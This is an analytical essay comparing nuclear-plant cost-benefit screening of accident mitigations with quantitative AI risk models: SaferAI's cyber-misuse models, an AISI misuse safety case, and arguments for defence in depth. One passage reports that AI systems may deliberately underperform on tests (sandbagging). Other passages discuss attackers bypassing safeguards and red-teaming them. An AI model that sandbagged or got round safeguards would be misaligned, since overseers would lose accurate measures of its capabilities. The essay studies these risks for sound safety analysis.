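The doubling in the worked example is an allowance for external events, which many plants' main risk models do not cover. An applicant sets this multiplier by comparing the core damage frequency from external events with the frequency from internal ones. In the Nuclear Energy Institute's illustration, a fire study gives a frequency of 27 in a million per year. The applicant divides that by three, because the study's method overestimates the frequency, and gets 9 in a million. Internal events contribute 8 in a million. The two are about equal, so the applicant doubles the benefits.

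Many plants have no estimate of how often earthquakes would cause accidents, because they have only checked whether their equipment would withstand an earthquake of a given size. If a plant has dealt with the weaknesses this check revealed, the institute treats the remaining earthquake risk as low and uses the fire result to represent all external events. The calculation usually omits high winds, floods and accidents at nearby facilities, because earlier studies typically put their contribution below one in a million per year.

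In the earlier algebra, doubling the benefits means assuming that L_O equals L_M and that o equals m. Each measure then gets credit for working as well against fires as against internal failures. This is wrong for some measures, such as better fire detection. For those measures, the institute tells applicants to leave out the multiplier and estimate the benefits separately. Applicants can do this because they know the missing risk is fire.

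Applicants also allow for uncertainty in core damage frequency. The NRC estimates that the 95th percentile of this frequency is typically two to five times the mean, and applicants multiply the benefits by a factor in that range as a sensitivity check. The choice of factor can change the result. The second means of ventilation in the table would fail with a factor of two, which raises its benefit to $940,000, but pass with a factor of three. The spray backup would fail even with a factor of five. If more measures pass under this check, the institute suggests that applicants might discuss the cautious assumptions made elsewhere in the analysis, so passing does not guarantee a place on the final list.

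That range covers only parameter uncertainty, not omitted failure modes. A filtered vent lets gas out of an overpressurised containment building while trapping much of the radioactive material. It scored zero in the main analysis and in both sensitivity runs the institute shows, so multiplying its score by two or five makes no difference.

Some omissions are easier to correct. If outside reviewers find a gap in the PRA, the applicant can revise the model and rerun it. The method can also understate the damage from accidents that are in the model. For example, its four cost headings would not include the closure of reactors elsewhere after an accident, although Japan shut down its whole fleet after the 2011 Fukushima accident. Such an error lowers the estimated benefit of every measure that prevents core damage by roughly the same proportion, so a multiplier is a reasonable remedy.

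None of the allowances helps a measure that protects only against failures missing from the model. These can include well-known threats as well as unrecognised ones. Sabotage, for example, is not among the external events that the institute lists. Accidents that strike several reactors at once, as when three melted down at Fukushima after the same tsunami, can also be left out, because applicants may analyse each reactor at a site separately or let one represent the others.

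### Second renewals and the 50% cut-off

An American reactor's first licence lasts 40 years. A first renewal extends operation to 60 years and a second to 80. If the NRC has already considered a SAMA analysis for a plant, a renewal applicant does not have to produce another, but it must report any "new and significant" information it is aware of. The Nuclear Energy Institute's *Model SLR New and Significant Assessment Approach for SAMA* (2019), which the NRC has also endorsed, explains how to decide what qualifies.

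Under this approach, new information is significant only if it points to a single measure that would be worth its cost and would reduce the maximum benefit by at least 50%, which means at least halving the plant's modelled severe-accident risk. The applicant first uses the current PRA to check whether any eligible measure might achieve that reduction. If none could, the review ends, and the applicant need not work out how many people now live near the plant. Otherwise, the applicant updates the estimate of accident consequences and carries out a cost-benefit analysis only for measures that still reach 50%.

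The institute took this cut-off from Limerick's own renewal application, which the NRC had accepted. The institute justifies the figure by analogy with a common rule in reactor risk analysis, which treats a component as significant if the risk would at least double without it. The NRC's legal test is also strict, requiring new information to give a "seriously different picture" of the environmental impacts.

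This is much stricter than the test at a first renewal. At the plant with a maximum benefit of $880,922, a new procedure that cost $20,000 and averted $400,000 of modelled harm would easily pass at a first renewal. At a second renewal, it would not count as significant, because it would reduce the maximum benefit by only 45%.

This review covers only measures that went through a full cost-benefit analysis at the plant but remain unimplemented, plus those that looked worthwhile at similar plants. The applicant does not have to reconsider a measure that the plant originally dropped in the first screen because it cost more than the maximum benefit. The same appears to apply to measures dropped there for very low benefit. The Nuclear Energy Institute counts the discovery of a hazard, such as an earthquake fault that nobody had analysed, as new information. But the measures most useful against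 that fault may have been dropped in the first screen because the old model did not include it, and the applicant would then have to reconsider them only if a similar plant had found them worthwhile.

### What happens to the survivors

In 1996 the NRC said it did not expect future analyses to find major design changes that would be worth their cost, and according to the Nuclear Energy Institute, experience with completed renewals has confirmed this. The measures that pass are mostly procedure changes and minor equipment changes, and cost explains much of this. The NRC puts the cost of hardware changes at several hundred thousand to a few million dollars, while a simple procedure change may cost only tens of thousands. At a plant where eliminating all modelled risk is worth less than $1 million, few hardware changes can pass.

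The low share of proposed measures that pass screening may mean that American plants are already so safe that little worthwhile remains to be added, or that the models miss much of what the rejected measures would do. The share doesn't distinguish between these explanations, because the benefit estimates come from the same models whose completeness is in question.

A company may not adopt a measure even if it passes the screen. The NRC expects applicants to look further at measures that may be worth their cost, but they do not have to adopt one as a condition of renewal unless it concerns managing ageing, the focus of the NRC's safety review at that stage. A company can therefore cite the screen to justify rejecting a measure, but seldom has to act on a favourable result.

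In July 2026 the NRC proposed a broad revision of its environmental rules that could end SAMA analysis for many licence renewals. SAMA analysis exists because environmental reviews have to consider alternatives. Kriha, Hill and Craddock (2026) explain in *NRC Proposes Sweeping NEPA Overhaul* that the proposal would create new exclusions from environmental review for renewals and other common decisions. Where a review still took place, the only alternative considered would usually be to refuse the licence. Reviews would still cover radiological effects, so severe accidents would remain relevant. The National Law Review's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission Issues Proposed Rule Streamlining Environmental Analysis* (2026) anticipates legal challenges, including the argument that the NRC has not shown that such broad classes of decisions lack significant environmental effects.

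## How the benefit of an AI safeguard is modelled

A nuclear reactor's owner can estimate the benefit of a safety measure by changing the plant's risk model to include it and rerunning the model. AI developers rarely have such a model. Under most of their published safety frameworks, they set thresholds for what an AI system can do, test whether a new system has crossed one, and apply safeguards if it has. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, object that capabilities are only the source of a risk. A developer who doesn't estimate the resulting harm can't work out how much of it a safeguard prevents.

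### From a list of attacks to a yearly loss

SaferAI, a French non-profit that works on AI risk management, proposes the method. It intends the method for the risks that the EU's Code of Practice calls systemic, which include biological weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control over AI, but has tested it in depth only on cyber-attacks.

Analysts begin by choosing scenarios, each of which combines an actor, a target and a type of attack. They take the options from existing lists, such as RAND's scale of hacking operations, which runs from OC1 (hobbyists) to OC5 (the top-priority work of the most capable states). The lists give 560 combinations for cyber-attacks. The analysts drop the implausible ones and favour those that have happened often and in which they expect AI to help the attacker.

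They then break each scenario into four factors, whose product is the expected yearly loss:

L = n × f × p × d

Here n is the number of attackers, f is the number of attempts each makes in a year, p is the chance that an attempt succeeds and d is the damage a successful attempt causes. To estimate p, the analysts list the steps an attack needs, using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of 14 attacker tactics. They then multiply the chances of completing each step given success in the one before. Because every step is necessary, a safeguard that halves the chance of completing any one of them halves the scenario's expected loss.

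The first set of numbers describes attackers who get no significant help from AI. Analysts draw these from crime statistics, case studies and security firms' reports, and an expert reviews them. To estimate the effect of AI, they use benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. They rank a benchmark's tasks by difficulty and ask experts to estimate the chance that a criminal group with full access to an AI system could complete a given step of an attack, if a particular task is the hardest that the system can reliably solve. Each expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and a level of confidence that the true value lies in that range. The experts discuss their answers and then revise them.

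Finally, a computer draws a value for every factor from one expert's ranges, multiplies the values together, and repeats this many times across all the experts. The output is a range of possible yearly losses for each level of AI capability. To score a safeguard, an analyst would change the factor it affects and run the simulation again.

### Nine models of cyber-attacks

In a companion paper, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) applied the method to nine scenarios. They compared losses without AI, with the best AI systems of October 2025, and with hypothetical systems that could solve every task in the two benchmarks they used.

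| Scenario | Attacker | Target | Expected loss with AI of October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing and invoice fraud | Amateur with up to $1,000 | Small and medium firms, regional banks | Largest rise |
| Data theft with bought passwords | One to three people with about $10,000 | Small and medium organisations with sensitive data | Rise |
| Stealing logins to sell | One to three people with about $10,000 | Small and medium firms | Rise |
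| Denial of service | Crime group with up to $1 million | Banks, retailers, telecoms firms | Rise |
| Ransomware | About ten people with $1 million | Small and medium firms | Rise |
| Ransomware | About ten people with $1 million | Large firms | Fall |
| Sabotage | Leading cyber-capable institution | Regional electricity distributor | Rise |
| Sabotage | Leading cyber-capable institution | Large multi-state electricity company | Rise |
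| Espionage | Top unit of a leading state | Large weapons contractor | Fall |

The estimates for the hypothetical systems were well above those for October 2025. In some scenarios the increase came mainly from AI increasing the number of attackers, and in others from AI making attacks more likely to succeed or more damaging.

Human experts estimated the effect of AI in only one of the nine scenarios, ransomware against small and medium firms. SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity specialists, and nine took part. A scenario with ten factors and five levels of difficulty requires each expert to give 50 sets of estimates, twice. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers used Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model, to play five invented experts, and had one human specialist look for implausible answers.

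In the ransomware scenario, the AI's probability estimates were on average within 6% of the human ones, but its estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. These gaps multiply, so the estimated increases in total loss could differ by more than a factor of ten.

The two falls in the table also need care. Part of the explanation that Murray and colleagues give is that the simulated experts expected AI tools to get in the way of very skilled attackers. The rest is an artefact of the ranges. For quantities without a natural upper limit, the researchers calculate the mean as

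μ = (a + 4m + b) / 6

where a and b are the lowest and highest values and m is the most likely one. Take a factor whose most likely value is 200 (these figures are invented). If it could lie anywhere between 60 and 640, the mean is 250. If an estimator keeps the same best guess but narrows the range to between 150 and 250, the mean drops to 200. The simulated experts often narrowed lopsided ranges in this way, so expected losses could fall by a fifth without anyone believing that the typical attack had become less harmful.

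### Where a safeguard enters the calculation

The nine models do not estimate the benefit of any AI safeguard. They assume that attackers have complete access to the AI system's dangerous capabilities, either by bypassing its safeguards or by using a modified open-weight model (one that anyone can download). Murray and colleagues say that a safeguard could be included as a further multiplier, the probability that an attacker obtains unrestricted access. They left this multiplier out because determined attackers could still defeat even the leading systems' safeguards, but they expect it to matter more as safeguards improve.

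The multiplier has to go in the right place. Let L₀ be the expected loss without AI, L₁ the loss when every attacker has full access to AI, and a the share of attackers who get that access. If the others carry on as before, the expected loss is

L₀ + a(L₁ − L₀)

and the modelled benefit of a safeguard that lowers a from 1 is (1 − a)(L₁ − L₀). Suppose that L₀ is $100 million, L₁ is $300 million and a safeguard keeps out half of the attackers. It averts $100 million. An analyst who multiplied the whole $300 million by one half would get $150 million, because that sum credits the safeguard with stopping attacks that criminals can make without AI.

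The difference L₁ − L₀ is the marginal risk, the harm that a system adds compared with a stated baseline. A safeguard's score is proportional to this risk, so the safeguard could pass or fail a screen depending on whether human or simulated experts estimate it. Suppose the human experts estimate the marginal risk at $200 million and the simulated experts estimate it at $20 million. A safeguard that costs $30 million and keeps out half of the attackers would then have a benefit of $100 million or $10 million, and would pass only if the human estimate were used. In the espionage scenario the marginal risk is negative, so a safeguard that kept spies from using AI would appear to do harm.

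The score also depends on which models other companies release. If attackers can switch to an equally capable open-weight model, *a* stays close to 1 whatever a single developer does.

### How firm the numbers are

Attackers publish little about their work, and victims often keep quiet. To estimate how many groups carry out the ransomware attack on small firms, the researchers started with 80 suitable groups. They assumed that 40% of these (32 groups) both encrypt and steal data, and that 29% of those 32 (about ten) get in by exploiting a software flaw. The 40% came from one website. Other sources reported data theft in 83% to 96% of ransomware cases, a slightly different measure. The researchers called the evidence unclear.

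They estimated how many attempts each group makes a year in three ways, getting 150 from a group's working capacity, 350 from past successes, and 400 from the income needed to keep a team motivated. They chose 200. If about 10% of attempts succeed, ten groups making 200 attempts each would succeed about 200 times a year. But there could plausibly be 1 to 40 groups, each making 75 to 500 attempts, so the yearly total could be as low as 75 attempts if both factors are at their minimum, or as high as 20,000 if both are at their maximum.

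One small experiment suggests that expert review catches some wrong probabilities. The researchers secretly altered three of the twelve probabilities they sent to a single reviewer, along with the reasons for those three, and he objected to all three. The experiment did not test whether a reviewer would notice that a scenario had been left out.

Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions directly on their figures without further validation, but think the figures are useful for comparisons, such as which risks deserve attention first. A screen also depends on the size of the estimates, because an error that inflated them all by the same factor could change which safeguards pass even though their order stayed the same.

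### What the models leave out

The analysts favoured scenarios based on attacks with a long history, so they were less likely to model new ones, such as an AI agent using self-spreading software against driverless cars. Murray and colleagues acknowledge this bias and think it may be justified over twelve months, since novel attacks are probably a small part of the risk in that period. That may be right for a yearly forecast, but it is a weaker justification for using the model to screen safeguards, because a rejected safeguard tends to stay rejected. The cyber paper states that a completely novel threat "would require a different risk modeling approach".

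Other omissions occur inside a scenario. Where an attacker has several ways to complete a step, the standard formula includes a "leak" term, λ, for ways that the analysts have not modelled:

P = 1 − (1 − λ)(1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

The leak term covers unlisted ways of completing a single step, much as Kaplan and Garrick's "other" row covers unlisted risks in a whole table. Murray and colleagues recognise its importance but set it to zero for simplicity. Suppose an attacker has two listed ways in, which work 20% and 10% of the time. With no leak, the chance of getting in is 28%, and a safeguard that closed both ways would appear to make the step impossible. If unlisted ways work 5% of the time, the chance is 31.6%, and the same safeguard lowers it to 5%. A general monitoring system that halved the leak would lower the chance from 31.6% to 29.8%, but it would have no modelled benefit if the leak were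 set to zero.

The models also hold people's behaviour fixed. The number of attackers does not depend on their chance of success, although easier attacks ought to attract more of them. A safeguard that halves the chance of success might also drive away a quarter of the groups, and the loss would then fall by 62.5% instead of half. Or the groups might switch to another kind of attack and cause some of the harm that way. The researchers left out new defences because they expect attackers to adopt AI faster than defenders. They also note that ransom payments and criminal methods change from year to year.

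The estimates also under-represent rare catastrophes, because the experts gave ranges for average losses and few people can judge intuitively how much a rare, enormous attack adds to an average. Murray and colleagues recommend modelling such attacks separately. The cyber models also count only economic harm, so the modelled benefit of a safeguard that prevents deaths at a hospital would include only the money saved.

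The models also omit the possibility that benchmark results understate what an AI system can do, either because the testers did not try hard enough or because the system deliberately underperformed (sandbagging). Murray and colleagues expect that, once included, this possibility will matter more than any other single parameter. Better testing would then be valuable in all nine scenarios, but the present models leave out this benefit.

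More detail would not simply solve these problems, because the detail that an analyst needs to compare safeguards also makes the model less complete. Narrow questions are easier to answer, and they show which step limits an attack. But Murray and colleagues concede that splitting a step into specific pathways "will inevitably miss some real-world possibilities" that an expert might have allowed for in a broader judgement. An analyst could avoid this by asking experts for the total yearly damage. Their estimates might include defenders' reactions and attacks that nobody had listed, but they would not show which safeguard to choose.

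### From red-team results to deterrence

SaferAI's models begin with the attack. Researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI systems, worked with several collaborators on a safety case that begins with the safeguard. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to deploy in a given setting. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical developer who wants to show that the safeguards on its AI assistant keep the risk of misuse acceptably low.

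The developer first hires a red team, people who try to misuse the assistant as an attacker would, to measure how much effort the safeguards add. Testing all the safeguards together is often impractical, so AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* describes testing them separately and combining the results into one estimate of how much the safeguards slow attackers down.

That estimate goes into what Clymer and colleagues call an uplift model. The developer first estimates the risk if it never deployed the assistant (the existing risk), based on how long a novice would need to cause a particular harm and how many novices would be willing to spend that long. It then estimates the risk if it deployed the assistant without safeguards, and uses the red team's results to work out how far the safeguards reduce that risk. The output is the remaining risk minus the existing risk, in a unit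 such as deaths or dollars a year.

The following figures are invented. Suppose that each attacker who sees the project through causes $1 million of harm on average.

| Situation | Time the project takes | Attackers who persist, per year | Expected yearly harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant not deployed | 24 months | 10 | $10m |
| Deployed without safeguards | 6 months | 100 | $100m |
| Deployed with safeguards | 16 months | 30 | $30m |

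The safeguards avert $70 million a year, and the protected assistant still adds $20 million to the risk that would exist without it. Further safeguards on the assistant could avert at most that $20 million on this pathway, because an attacker who finds the assistant too troublesome can attack without it.

The red team's work supports the figure of sixteen months but not the number of people who would persist for that long. If that number were 60 instead of 30, the safeguards would avert only $40 million, even though the test results would be the same. Evidence about how long attackers persist is likely to be scarce, since few explain why they gave up.

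For SaferAI's baseline, Murray and colleagues use a world in which AI gives attackers no real help, and they compare it with one in which attackers use AI. Clymer and colleagues compare a world with the assistant being assessed to a world without it, in which attackers may already have other AI systems. If those systems are nearly as useful to attackers, the risk is already high without the new assistant, and its safeguards avert less.

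A safeguard can also fail in ways that red-teaming would not reveal. For example, testing Anthropic's biological-weapons filters on ordinary traffic would not have revealed that they were off for contractors. AISI expects that after deployment more people will try to get round safeguards and that some will find new ways to do so. The safety case therefore includes a continuing signal of risk, such as repeated testing or rewards for reporting weaknesses, so that the developer can improve its safeguards if the risk becomes unacceptable. AISI also says that developers may need to update their threat models as new pathways to harm emerge. Monitoring and response are thus part of the safety case, but in the uplift model their benefit is measured by their effect on the pathway under study.

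### Starting from the system

To leave fewer gaps, an analyst can start with the AI system instead of with known attacks, as Wisakanto and colleagues (2025) do in their framework for probabilistic risk assessment of AI. According to Murray and colleagues, analysts using the framework identify hazards by considering the system's capabilities, its knowledge of particular subjects and its affordances (what its setting allows it to do, such as run code or send messages). They trace how each hazard could lead to harm, both forwards from an initial event and backwards from a bad outcome, and consider what might spread or worsen it, including deliberate exploitation.

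A search of this kind can find harms that have never happened, which a list of past attacks cannot. Murray and colleagues complain that it can yield an overwhelming number of scenarios. Analysts still have to choose which ones to study in depth, so they may leave some out knowingly instead of by oversight. That is an improvement, because a developer can revisit a written list of what it set aside.

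To keep the work manageable, Wisakanto and colleagues make a rough estimate by multiplying the probability that a capability exists, the probability that someone misuses it if it exists, and the probability that the misuse causes harm. They then place the result in one of several broad bands, which span orders of magnitude, and combine it with a level of severity. Broad bands reflect how thin the evidence is, but they can hide a safeguard's benefit when used for screening. If a band runs from one in 1,000 to one in 100, a safeguard that cuts a risk from eight in 1,000 to two in 1,000 leaves it in the same band. An analyst who compared only the bands would record no benefit, even though the safeguard removed three quarters of the risk.

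### Which safeguards score well

With all these methods, the easiest safeguards to score are those that act on a named step of a named scenario. Measure A, the misuse classifier in the earlier invented example, is one of these. A red team can measure how much the classifier slows attackers, and an analyst can put the result into the access multiplier or the uplift model.

A safeguard can score badly just because of which steps the analysts chose to model. Their ransomware model for small firms includes only steps that an attack needs in order to succeed. It therefore omits persistence, the tactic of keeping access to a network after a restart or a change of password, because an attacker who works quickly can succeed without it. Yet the analysts cite a figure that 82% of ransomware attacks in 2022 used persistence. A filter that stopped an AI system from helping with it would have no modelled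 benefit, although it might hinder many real attackers. In some of the other models, the analysts set the success rate of preparatory steps to 100%, so an obstacle to preparation would change the modelled risk only if somebody also adjusted another factor.

The model can still give some credit to measure B, logging with an incident response team. The team can reduce the number of attempts by closing attackers' accounts and reduce the damage by warning victims early. An analyst could enter a small reduction in each of the nine scenarios, and together these might add up to more than a specialised filter achieves in one. However, someone would have to estimate each reduction, and a response team is harder to test than a filter because its performance depends on the incident.

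## The case for keeping basic protections whatever the model shows

Some safeguards exist to limit the damage when the analysis behind the other safeguards is wrong. They will usually get a low score for risk reduction under that same analysis. People who would keep them anyway argue that the low score is to be expected, so it is no reason to remove them.

Hansson (2006), in *Safe Design*, illustrates this with an imaginary ship whose builder has a convincing plan to make it unsinkable. A risk analysis puts the probability of sinking so low that lifeboats would cost more than $1 billion for each life they could be expected to save, and that money would save far more people elsewhere. Hansson thinks a good engineer should fit the lifeboats anyway, because the calculation may be wrong and the result may be a disaster. The Titanic had sixteen compartments meant to be watertight, and because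 people believed it was unsinkable, it carried lifeboats for only about half of those on board.

### Errors that have no probability

Engineers have long protected structures against their own mistakes by making them stronger than the calculations require. A bridge with a safety factor of 2 can, on paper, carry twice the greatest load it will meet in practice. Hansson reports that standard accounts of structural mechanics give five things a safety factor is supposed to cover:

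- loads heavier than anyone foresaw
- materials worse than anyone foresaw
- an imperfect theory of how the structure fails
- ways of failing that nobody knows about
- human error, for example in the design

Engineers can often describe variation in loads and materials with probability distributions, although they seldom have enough data to be sure of the extremes. Two distributions may fit the test results equally well but give very different probabilities for the rare weak beam. Hansson argues that the other three items are different in kind, because nobody can determine probabilities for them to enter into the calculation. He finds it hard to see how a calculation could include a correction for the possibility that it is wrong.

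Spare strength helps whether the problem is a bad batch of steel or an arithmetic error, and engineers don't have to know in advance which it will be. It doesn't protect against everything, though. A stronger bridge deck doesn't help if the river washes away the foundations, and Hansson notes that engineers typically choose each safety factor for a particular failure mechanism, such as bending or metal fatigue.

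Independent barriers protect against more kinds of failure. Sweden plans to put its nuclear waste in copper canisters, surround them with clay that would filter any leak, and bury everything deep in rock chosen to slow whatever got through the clay. Hansson says that not all of these barriers are necessary by the usual standards of probabilistic risk assessment (PRA). The argument for keeping them all is that the copper might fail for a reason missing from the calculations, and the clay might still work.

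Hansson and his co-authors see a use for risk models but object to letting the calculation alone decide whether a barrier should exist. Möller and Hansson (2008), in *Principles of engineering safety*, collected 24 principles from the safety engineering literature, including safety reserves and designs that fail safely. They argue that important aspects of these methods make more sense when risk, where the probabilities are known, is distinguished from uncertainty, where they are not. Doorn and Hansson (2011), in *Should probabilistic design replace safety factors?*, conclude that the two approaches complement each other. They consider PRA particularly useful for setting priorities and evaluating the effects of safety measures, which is most of what a screen does.

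### Two readings of defence in depth

The nuclear industry began to develop defence in depth in the 1950s. In 1967 an official of the Atomic Energy Commission, which then regulated American reactors, described three lines of defence. The first was to build plants well enough that accidents do not start, the second to add systems that stop mishaps from growing, and the third to limit the escape of radioactive material if those mishaps grow anyway.

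Once engineers had risk models, they had to decide whether a model could justify removing one of these lines of defence. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, which advises the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), took up this question in a letter to the agency's chairman, *The Role of Defense in Depth in a Risk-Informed Regulatory System* (1999). The committee attached a paper in which Sorensen, Apostolakis and colleagues distinguish what they call the structuralist and rationalist readings of defence in depth.

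On the structuralist reading of defence in depth, designers and regulators ask what would happen if each barrier failed, provide for that failure, and then ask the same about the new provision. Regulations therefore require a reactor to have a containment building and an emergency plan, regardless of how likely anyone thinks it is that they will be needed. Designers can use a risk model to measure how well a plant has achieved defence in depth, but not to justify leaving it out.

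In the rationalist view, defence in depth means the protections people add to compensate for uncertainty and gaps in their knowledge of accidents. The regulator first sets numerical limits, such as a maximum frequency of core damage. Analysts use PRA to show that the plant meets them, then consider how uncertain the analysis is and what it may have missed. Engineers add protection for those weaknesses, so people rely on judgement only after taking the analysis as far as it can go.

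The two readings could lead to different reactor designs. The committee accepts in its letter that, under the rationalist reading, a plant might conceivably meet its limit on large early releases without a containment building, which a structuralist would insist on.

Neither reading supports a screen that counts harm the model leaves out as zero. The fire models of the time did not include the effects of smoke on equipment, so a barrier against smoke would have had no modelled benefit. The committee was still ready to require such barriers. It said regulators would have to prescribe how much protection was enough, because nobody could calculate it.

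But the committee knew about smoke. A rationalist who has no idea that something is missing has nothing to compensate for, and may remove a layer because the analysis looks good. A structuralist would still have that layer. Similarly, an AI developer could keep measure B, logging with an incident response team, because something has to come after prevention. A developer that keeps it only while it doubts its threat model may drop it too early, since developers are likely to have too few doubts exactly when they have overlooked something.

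Sorensen and his co-authors nonetheless expected the rationalist reading to prevail eventually, because they thought it had the stronger theoretical foundation. One of them, Apostolakis, later welcomed using risk models to drop requirements that add little to safety. The group made the move to the rationalist reading conditional on experience with PRA and on models that could adequately treat most of the phenomena of interest. Reactor models did not meet that condition in 1999, after a quarter of a century of work. It is hard to argue that AI risk models meet it now, when the nine cyber-attack models described earlier cover only known attacks and include no safeguards.

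### When the argument is likelier to fail than the system

Hansson treats the possibility of error as something that cannot go into the sum. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, put it in, if only roughly. When a report gives the probability of a catastrophe, they point out, it really gives the probability on the assumption that its own argument is sound. Let X be the catastrophe and A the soundness of the argument (this A has nothing to do with the classifier called A earlier). Then

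P(X) = P(X|A)·P(A) + P(X|not A)·P(not A)

The report supplies only P(X|A). Suppose a model puts the yearly chance of catastrophe at one in a million. Suppose also that there is a 1% chance that the model is unsound, in which case the chance of catastrophe is one in a thousand. Then

P(X) = (0.000001 × 0.99) + (0.001 × 0.01) ≈ 0.000011

The first term is about one in a million and the second is ten in a million, so the real risk is about eleven times the reported one. Most of it comes from the possibility that the model is wrong.

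A screen can then rank safeguards in the wrong order. A safeguard that halves the modelled risk and does nothing else lowers the chance of catastrophe by about 0.5 in a million. Another safeguard may have no modelled benefit but prevent a tenth of the catastrophes that happen when the model is wrong. That lowers the chance by one in a million, twice as much.

Retraction rates offer one check on whether 1% is a reasonable figure for the chance that an argument is unsound. Ord and colleagues reported a raw rate of about six in 100,000 papers in a large biomedical database, but one statistical estimate put it between one in 1,000 and one in 100 if every journal received the scrutiny that the leading ones do. Many flawed papers are never retracted, so the rate of serious error is presumably higher. Ord and colleagues also examined a safety argument for a particle collider at Brookhaven in New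 York State, in which the estimated risk of turning the Earth into an exotic form of matter was below two in a billion per year. The argument took about 30 steps. If each had only a one in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be 0.3%, more than a million times the estimated risk. The collider had run for five years before two researchers noticed a gap in the argument. After they corrected it, the estimated risk was still tiny.

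A reported probability is less informative by itself the smaller it is. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) recounts that a physicist at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, spoke of a chance below 10⁻⁴⁰ that its collider would cause a black-hole disaster. At that level, practically all of the remaining risk is that the physics or the reasoning is mistaken.

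Ord and colleagues argue that when a reported probability is close to zero, doubt about the argument behind it should raise the estimate, because there is hardly any room below it. They agree that in general an unsound argument could just as easily have overstated the danger. In their main example, correcting for this doubt raises a reported risk of one in a billion to one in a million. They accept that their own paper may be wrong, but a reader who thinks there is a 90% chance that the correction is mistaken should still settle on about one in ten million, a hundred times the reported figure.

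The correction matters much less when the modelled risk is high. If a model gives a 10% chance of catastrophe and has a 1% chance of being unsound, the correction can add no more than about one percentage point. It therefore changes little for some people who worry about AI, because they put the chance of disaster at 10% or more. It matters most as an objection to a developer's claim that the risk is negligible.

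The formula is also difficult to use for choosing safeguards because "not A" covers every way of being wrong, including a bad estimate of a threat the model includes. If a developer has badly underestimated one kind of misuse, the best remedy may be a better classifier for that misuse, which the screen already tends to favour. The formula therefore supports choosing B only if much of the extra risk comes from omitted failure modes that B would reduce.

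To apply the formula to Hansson's ship, suppose the calculated chance of sinking is one in a million a year and the other figures are as above. The lifeboats then cost about $91 million per life saved instead of $1 billion, which is still nine times the usual $10 million value of a life. If the chance that the calculation is unsound were 10%, the cost would fall to about $10 million and the lifeboats would roughly break even. So whether the lifeboats are worth their price depends on how much one distrusts the calculation. Hansson would probably answer that nobody can meaningfully quantify that distrust. He may be right, but then he is asking the shipowner to spend a very large sum on a benefit that nobody can estimate.

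### Threats that AI safety frameworks do not describe

Collman, Rogero and Brewer make a similar complaint about AI developers in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*. They wrote it for a series from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit known for its warnings about human extinction from AI. Contributors to the series speak for themselves, not for the whole institute. The paper reviews the frameworks that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published by early 2025.

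They judge a framework by how well it manages the threats that people concretely understand, whether it offers ways to understand more, and whether it accounts for threats not yet understood. They compare this to crossing a minefield, which requires avoiding the mines one can detect, getting better at detecting them, and not stepping on those one can't yet detect. They found attempts at the first in most of the frameworks and some limited attention to the second, but the third was largely absent. They argue that mature industries assume they have probably missed something important, and prepare both to find it and to prevent a catastrophe if it occurs before they do.

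Collman and colleagues' best example is Anthropic's policy of March 2025, which required the company to make a compelling case that no threat model it had left unevaluated posed substantial risk. Yet the policy also named highly persuasive AI as a potential risk and left it out of the company's commitments because the capability was not yet well enough understood. Collman and colleagues reply that a risk can reasonably be left out because it is small, but not because it is poorly understood. They credit OpenAI for promising to look for unknown categories of catastrophic risk and track them as they emerge. But a search helps only after it has found something, and an unknown risk can cause harm before then.

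They also argue that if a system has been strongly optimised to exploit weaknesses, covering 99% of the possible lines of attack may stop only 1% of the attacks, because the attacks will come through the remaining 1%. The formulas above do not account for this. In such a case, the omitted part of the risk grows as the developer closes the listed routes, so a cost-benefit calculation that treats it as fixed will overvalue specialised filters and undervalue anything that works across routes.

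The review is dated in places. For instance, Anthropic's Risk Report of August 2026 has a separate term for harm through pathways that it does not list. The review also supports only half of the case for basic protections. Collman and colleagues agree that the lists are incomplete, but they do not ask developers to keep a standard set of layers. They want a numerical estimate of total risk that includes unknown threats, a stated limit on acceptable risk, and a halt if the estimate exceeds that limit. They doubt that developers could devise adequate safeguards against a hostile superintelligence. Hansson would keep basic protections without a numerical estimate, whereas Collman and colleagues want the estimate even if it is a guess.

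### How many layers, and which ones

A developer who accepts these arguments still has to know when to stop adding protection. Sorensen and his co-authors admit that neither of their readings offers a reliable way to tell when there is enough. They write that both ultimately depend on knowledgeable people discussing the risks and agreeing on what to provide. Hansson also doesn't say at what price he would leave the lifeboats off.

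Older branches of engineering have conventions for how much protection is enough, such as building for twice the expected load. Clausen and Cantwell, in *Reasoning with Safety Factor Rules*, argue that such rules are methods for making decisions, not criteria for which decisions are right, and that they are useful because they are simple and because people often cannot or will not put off a decision. That is a fair defence of a factor of 2 for bridges, where long experience shows roughly how bridges built that way perform. AI developers have no comparable record, and it isn't clear what quantity they would double.

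The advisory committee proposed a more formal answer, in which the NRC would limit the uncertainty of each safety result as well as the result itself. A plant that exceeded the uncertainty limit would need more protection or a lower estimated risk. This gives a stopping point, but the committee conceded that setting the limits would take considerable judgement, especially for uncertainties that PRA does not quantify, such as those from omitted failure modes. It suggested limiting only the uncertainty that PRA can quantify, and setting that limit low enough to leave room for the rest. The NRC's *Use of Defense in Depth in Risk-Informing NMSS Activities*, which deals with nuclear materials, likewise calls for criteria of acceptable risk, arguing that the right balance of layers depends on them.

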